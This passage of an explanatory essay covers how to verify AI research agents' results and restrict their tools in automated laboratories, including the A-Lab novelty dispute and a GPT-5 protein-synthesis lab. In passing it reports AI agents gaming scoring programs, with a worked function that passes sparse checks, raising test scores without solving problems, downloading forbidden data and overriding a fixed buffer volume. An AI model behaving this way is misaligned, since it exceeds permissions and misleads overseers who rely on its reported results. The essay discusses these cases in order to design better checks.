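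The team had to put a lot of work into writing scoring programs that AlphaEvolve could not exploit. One problem was to find the largest sofa that can go around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments may miss the sofa passing through a wall between checks, so the team gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter scoring, AlphaEvolve found the best known shape.

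A smaller example shows why checking a limited number of points is risky. Suppose an agent has to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never exceeds 1 and has the largest possible area under it. The correct answer is the constant function 1, with an area of 1. The scoring program calculates the area exactly but checks the limit only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent submits

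f(x) = 1 + 100 sin²(10πx)

The sine is zero and f(x) is exactly 1 at every point the program checks. Between those points, f(x) rises as high as 101. The area under the curve is 51, so the program gives it a score 51 times the highest an honest answer could earn.

Checking a thousand evenly spaced points would not help, because the agent could use a faster wave that returns to 1 at all of them. Secret random points would catch such a wave almost immediately, but they could miss a very narrow, very tall spike. A thousand random points would have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a spike one millionth as wide as the interval.

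The scoring program needs to know what happens between the points. Suppose it can establish that the function's slope is never steeper than S, and that neighbouring test points are a distance D apart. No point on the interval is more than D/2 from a test point, so the function can rise by at most SD/2 above the nearest tested value. If every tested value is at or below

1 − SD/2

then the function cannot exceed 1 anywhere. With a maximum slope of 2 and test points 0.1 apart, the program would require tested values of at most 0.9. This rejects some valid functions, including the constant function 1 if the program uses the same slope limit for every candidate. Using 1,001 points raises the limit to 0.999, so a more thorough check wastes less.

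Even when a search only finds examples, people can learn from them. AlphaEvolve's constructions for one problem about sets of points gave Tao ideas for new constructions, and he then wrote the proofs for them himself.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no scoring program could finish testing. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof, formalized in Lean, that n^2.25 steps are almost enough to multiply two n-by-n matrices for all sufficiently large n. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method takes about n^2.79 steps when applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

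### When checking the outcome is enough

Checking an AI research agent's results can replace rules about its methods if the check is easy to run, covers everything that matters and can't be tampered with, and if the agent's search does no harm.

Checking has to take little time and effort because an agent left free to choose its methods may produce a great many candidates. AlphaEvolve can score thousands of programs in the time a laboratory might need for one experiment. The human part of the check can take the most effort, as when someone has to read 10,000 lines of definitions to find out what a theorem says. Computing power could also become a limit. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that the current approach to independent checking does not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that people are now proposing (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

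A complete check covers everything that people will rely on. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, whereas a held-out test covers only the questions in it. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers raised their scores on such tests without solving the problem. Whether a check is complete also depends on what the result is for. The proof about 3-SAT establishes that the algorithm is fast on enormous inputs, but it would mislead anyone who expected a faster program.

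Tampering is a risk even in Lean. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous open conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of a second checker because each had a bug (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). Lean's developers fixed the kernel and later added several more checkers, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those two run on different underlying software, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both. The checkers have to keep improving, because agents that get better at proving theorems may also get better at finding flaws in the checkers.

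Even a perfect check of a proof cannot undo harm done during the search for it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing equipment to do it. Claude's search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did no such harm, but mathematicians still limit what AI-written code can do on their machines. When Buzzard first tried to compile Claude's proof on his own computer, he put it in a sandbox because the code could in theory have deleted all his files.

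## Autonomous laboratories and restricted tools

A sandbox can stop AI-written code from deleting someone's files, but an agent that controls a furnace or mixes chemicals can damage equipment or injure people. Experiments are also slow and use up materials, so limits on an agent's tools matter more in a laboratory than in mathematics.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It points out that ordinary laboratory safety rules assume someone present can judge a situation and step in. A chemist who sees a flask boiling over will turn off the heat, but a language model may write a valid command to keep heating it, because it has not learned about physical dangers through laboratory training and experience. The paper calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

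### How to restrict a laboratory agent

The most basic restriction is a list of permitted operations. In *PUDA* (2026), software that connects agents to laboratory equipment, the agent picks a named command and supplies the settings. Human-reviewed programs then operate the device, and the agent cannot rewrite them during an experiment. Before a command reaches a machine, PUDA can check that the command exists and that the full sequence of commands, called the protocol, has the right structure.

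A permitted command can still be dangerous with the wrong settings, so laboratories also limit quantities and materials. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that simulates each run in advance and rejects any that would overfill a container, shake a sample too fast or combine chemicals that react dangerously. It has to check combinations because two materials that are safe separately can be hazardous together, as when bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas. Doubling a list of chemicals roughly quadruples the pairs that someone has to assess, from 190 pairs for 20 chemicals to 780 for 40.

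A laboratory can require human approval for riskier steps. PUDA can make an agent explain its plan and wait for permission before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample.

*AIMBio-Mat* (2026) expresses the agent's remaining choice as a formula:

xₜ₊₁ ∈ arg max aₜ(x), subject to x ∈ A_allowed ∩ A_safe

Here aₜ(x) is the software's estimate of how useful experiment x would be, A_allowed is the set of experiments the laboratory's rules permit, and A_safe is the set considered safe and ethical. The software recommends the most useful experiment that belongs to both sets. A human reviewer can accept the recommendation, override it or ask for more evidence, and the platform should log the reviewer's choice.

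Software has to enforce these limits because an agent may ignore an instruction, as one did when it downloaded forbidden test data for a protein project. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter between an agent and an apparatus that traps charged atoms. It blocks unsafe commands, such as those that exceed a power limit. Its designers assume that the agent is not malicious but may reason badly or be misled by text in an error message. The filter protects only the hardware and does not check whether an experiment makes sense.

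An agent can do useful work with restricted tools. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent looked for the best oxidant for a chemical reaction by choosing which samples to measure next. It could not operate the instrument directly or change the limits that researchers had approved. The agent identified the best oxidant and how much of it to use, and an independent analysis of the data produced the same ranking.

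### The A-Lab's fixed loop

The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Its software consists of specialized algorithms rather than a general-purpose language model, and it follows a fixed loop. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the steps:

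1. The software proposes up to five recipes for a target material, based on published recipes for similar materials.
2. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients and heat them for four hours.
3. A machine directs X-rays at the resulting powder. The X-rays form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and the software uses it to estimate which compounds the powder contains.
4. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, another algorithm proposes a new recipe. The loop continues until a recipe works or the available ones run out.

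The algorithm learns from failed attempts. For instance, if two recipes produce the same intermediate compounds, it does not pursue both, which can reduce the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

People chose the targets using a database of computed materials. They excluded radioactive, very rare and toxic elements, as well as materials that would react with air. They listed mercury and arsenic as the toxic elements, but several of the targets contained lead, so what gets excluded depends a great deal on who writes the list.

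The paper first appeared in *Nature* in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

### Known materials reported as new

Four months later, chemists at Princeton and University College London disputed the central claim. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined those 41 materials and two more that people had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 materials that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

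| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerned how different metal atoms are distributed in a crystal. In the predicted compound Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement. This would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years, in which the two metals are scattered at random.

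The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports this. It measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. If the size changes evenly with the composition, the share of magnesium is

(4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74

This is very close to the three magnesium atoms in every four metal atoms that the recipe called for.

For some other targets, X-rays could not have settled the question. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and random versions of one lead compound produce nearly the same pattern. The A-Lab could not make any other kind of measurement, so it could not collect the evidence needed to tell them apart.

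The procedure's logic was also flawed, according to Leeman and colleagues, because the A-Lab looked for evidence of the target without seriously considering whether known materials could explain the same pattern. The A-Lab could follow this procedure perfectly and repeat the mistake with every target, like The AI Scientist when it selected experiments by their test scores.

Outsiders could find these errors from the published record, but with some difficulty. Leeman and colleagues extracted the measurements from images of the X-ray plots. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the data, so they reconstructed the values from two other curves, which they admit gave lower-quality data. They also compared the structure files in the supplement with the original predictions. Neither check would have been possible if only a list of the 41 successes had been published.

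The A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* in 2026. It says that "new" was meant to describe materials new to the platform, not necessarily to science, and the paper's title no longer contains the word "novel". The team removed one compound that it had included in the training data by mistake, then re-examined the other 40 by hand. It confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, and reviewers assessed this new analysis. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the table.)

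The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The two sides still seem to disagree about how many samples the A-Lab identified correctly. This is partly because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues often regard that version as a known material.

### Robin and its human experimenters

Robin, an AI agent built by the research organization FutureHouse, chooses experiments but has no equipment to run them. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

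Robin read the literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It proposed drugs, and people tested ten of them on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results, picked out a promising drug and proposed an experiment to find out how that drug worked. It then suggested a second set of drugs, of which ripasudil was the best. Doctors already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

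FutureHouse reports that Robin generated every hypothesis, chose every experiment and analyzed all the data. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, with further tests in human retinal cells. No patient has yet benefited, and Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team told The Scientist that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment.

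Robin had more intellectual freedom than the A-Lab, which could only vary recipes for targets that people had picked. People ran Robin's experiments, which made that freedom much less risky because they handled every sample and could have refused a dangerous step. But the pace of the work then depended on how quickly they could run the experiments.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, automated most of the physical work as well. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein. They made the protein using cell-free protein synthesis, which extracts the protein-making machinery from cells and runs it in a chemical mixture.

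GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres. In the standard setup, 5 microlitres were cell extract, 2 were DNA and 2 were a basic buffer. GPT-5 could fill the remaining 11 with chemicals from a list. It chose 78 mixtures per plate, and the robots made four copies of each. GPT-5 could not change the protein, leave out the control wells or write the robots' instructions. A program checked every design against the rules, and the team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some failed.

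The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. However, the team took the $698 figure from another laboratory's paper instead of measuring it under its own conditions. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract partway through, so GPT-5's choices may explain only part of the gain. The mixtures may not work for every protein, since a standard test detected only six of the twelve other proteins the team tried to make with one of them.

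Two of the 480 plates that the robots ran had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed amount of buffer to make room for other chemicals, which made the total volume too large. The team added a check to prevent a recurrence. In the other, a unit conversion error left nothing but two sugars in every well. Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, at less than 1% of executed designs. But that figure excludes designs that the program rejected, so it describes GPT-5 and the program together rather than GPT-5 alone.

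The team also tried having a second language model criticize the designs, then choosing those with the best scores. This had no clear benefit. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and the cost kept falling in rounds without scoring.

### Slow and partial answers

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues (2026) argue that biology is harder for AI agents than mathematics because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. An agent therefore has to learn from few, noisy results.

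Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, and a positive result in a dish of cells is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the chance to 31%. A second, independent positive result raises it to 64%. Repeating the same test in the same kind of cells may add much less, because whatever caused a false positive the first time could cause another.

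The protein experiments show that a convenient test can mislead. The team did most of the screening in 384-well plates but measured the final cost in larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the plates. Another mixture produced more in the plates, 0.78, but less in tubes, 2.77. An agent that saw only the plate results would have preferred the second mixture.

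Few systems have convincingly closed the loop between hypothesis and physical experiment. Ding and colleagues count nine closed-loop systems in their survey, but physical experiments had externally validated the loop in only one, CAMEO. CAMEO is a materials system from 2020 and predates today's language-model agents.

Zitnik and colleagues suggest that AI should review hypotheses as results arrive and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose the experiments. Robin already chooses experiments itself, so this proposal may be too cautious for low-risk work. But human approval takes relatively little time in a slow laboratory. Ginkgo's plates usually incubated for 20 hours, so a ten-minute review of each design would add less than 1% to that time. The same review would take longer than many computational experiments.

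### Discoveries outside the list

An agent cannot discover anything that requires an operation it isn't allowed to use. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 remaining targets, and in 11 cases the reaction was too slow. Chemists often deal with this by grinding the powder again or heating it for longer, but the A-Lab's algorithm could do neither. People who reground some of its samples and heated them to higher temperatures reported making two more targets.

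Leeman and colleagues dispute both additions, which weakens this example. One was the magnesium and nickel compound, and the other was already known. But the general point holds, since nobody had excluded regrinding for safety; the developers hadn't built it into the system.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a case in which freedom was useful. Its agents were looking for short strands of DNA that bind to one target and not to others. When the strands began binding too widely, the agents worked out why from the sequencing data and switched to different structures. A rule that fixed the type of structure in advance would have prevented the switch.

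A short list also helps when every experiment is expensive, because adding ten optional chemicals multiplies the number of possible combinations by about a thousand, before considering amounts. Smith and colleagues believe that keeping GPT-5 away from the robots' instructions helped it concentrate on biology instead of debugging software, although they did not test this.

### Widening the list in stages

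The protein project started with a limited list of chemicals and extended it. In its notes, GPT-5 kept suggesting chemicals it did not have. The team asked it to rank these suggestions, bought the commercially available ones and added them for later rounds. Several ended up in the best mixtures. From the fourth of the six rounds, GPT-5 also had a computer, internet access and the paper describing the best published method.

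Performance improved sharply in that round, but the better DNA and cell extract arrived at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new tools contributed. The team also extended the list to get better results, not because GPT-5 had passed a test of reliability. Still, letting an agent request a new material and having people decide whether to supply it seems a sensible way to reduce the drawbacks of a restricted list.

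A laboratory could widen an agent's permissions for operations in a similar way. It might first let the agent propose an operation for people to carry out, as with Robin. Robots could then perform it after a person approves each run, and later without approval but within narrow bounds. Regrinding a powder could pass through these stages quickly, while raising a furnace's maximum temperature should take longer.

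How many successful runs should a laboratory require? If an operation goes wrong with probability r each time, the chance of n runs without an accident is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

r ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without an accident, one can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%. That may be enough if the worst outcome is a wasted plate. To show that the risk is below one in 100,000, the laboratory would need 300,000 clean runs, which would take about 300 years at 480 plates every six months.

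A good record can therefore justify giving an agent more freedom where mistakes are easy to repair, but it provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. To guard against those, the laboratory needs limits that work even if the agent is wrong, such as a furnace that physically cannot exceed a certain temperature, or quantities of material too small to cause a serious explosion.

The record should also include the dangerous designs that the software blocked. If an agent has never caused an accident only because the software rejected a tenth of its protocols, it has not shown that it can work safely without the software. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the laboratory should repeat at least some of the tests.

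### Harm during the work

The simple formula for the value of a run, introduced near the start, left out harm done during the work, such as an explosion. If h is the chance of an accident and D is the damage it does, the formula becomes

V = pB − f(1 − d)L − c − hD

In the earlier example, the free agent with better checking scored 13 and the constrained agent scored 8. Suppose the free agent also has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does 10,000 points of damage, while the constrained agent's restrictions prevent such an accident. The free agent then loses 10 points on average and scores 3. Even if its checks caught every false finding, it would score only 7. Restricted tools reduce h, and limits on quantities reduce D.

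The argument is much weaker for experiments that cannot do serious damage. GPT-5's two flawed plates wasted some chemicals and robot time, and the team could run more plates. Requiring a person to approve every mixture would have added work without preventing much harm.

Some harm comes from what an experiment produces or teaches people to do. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the ability to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity. In this experiment, people chose a harmless protein and supplied the DNA. If a later agent could order its own DNA, a program that checked only volumes and plate layouts would not detect a dangerous sequence. The laboratory would have to screen the sequence before making it, because the dangerous material would already exist by the time anyone tested the protein.
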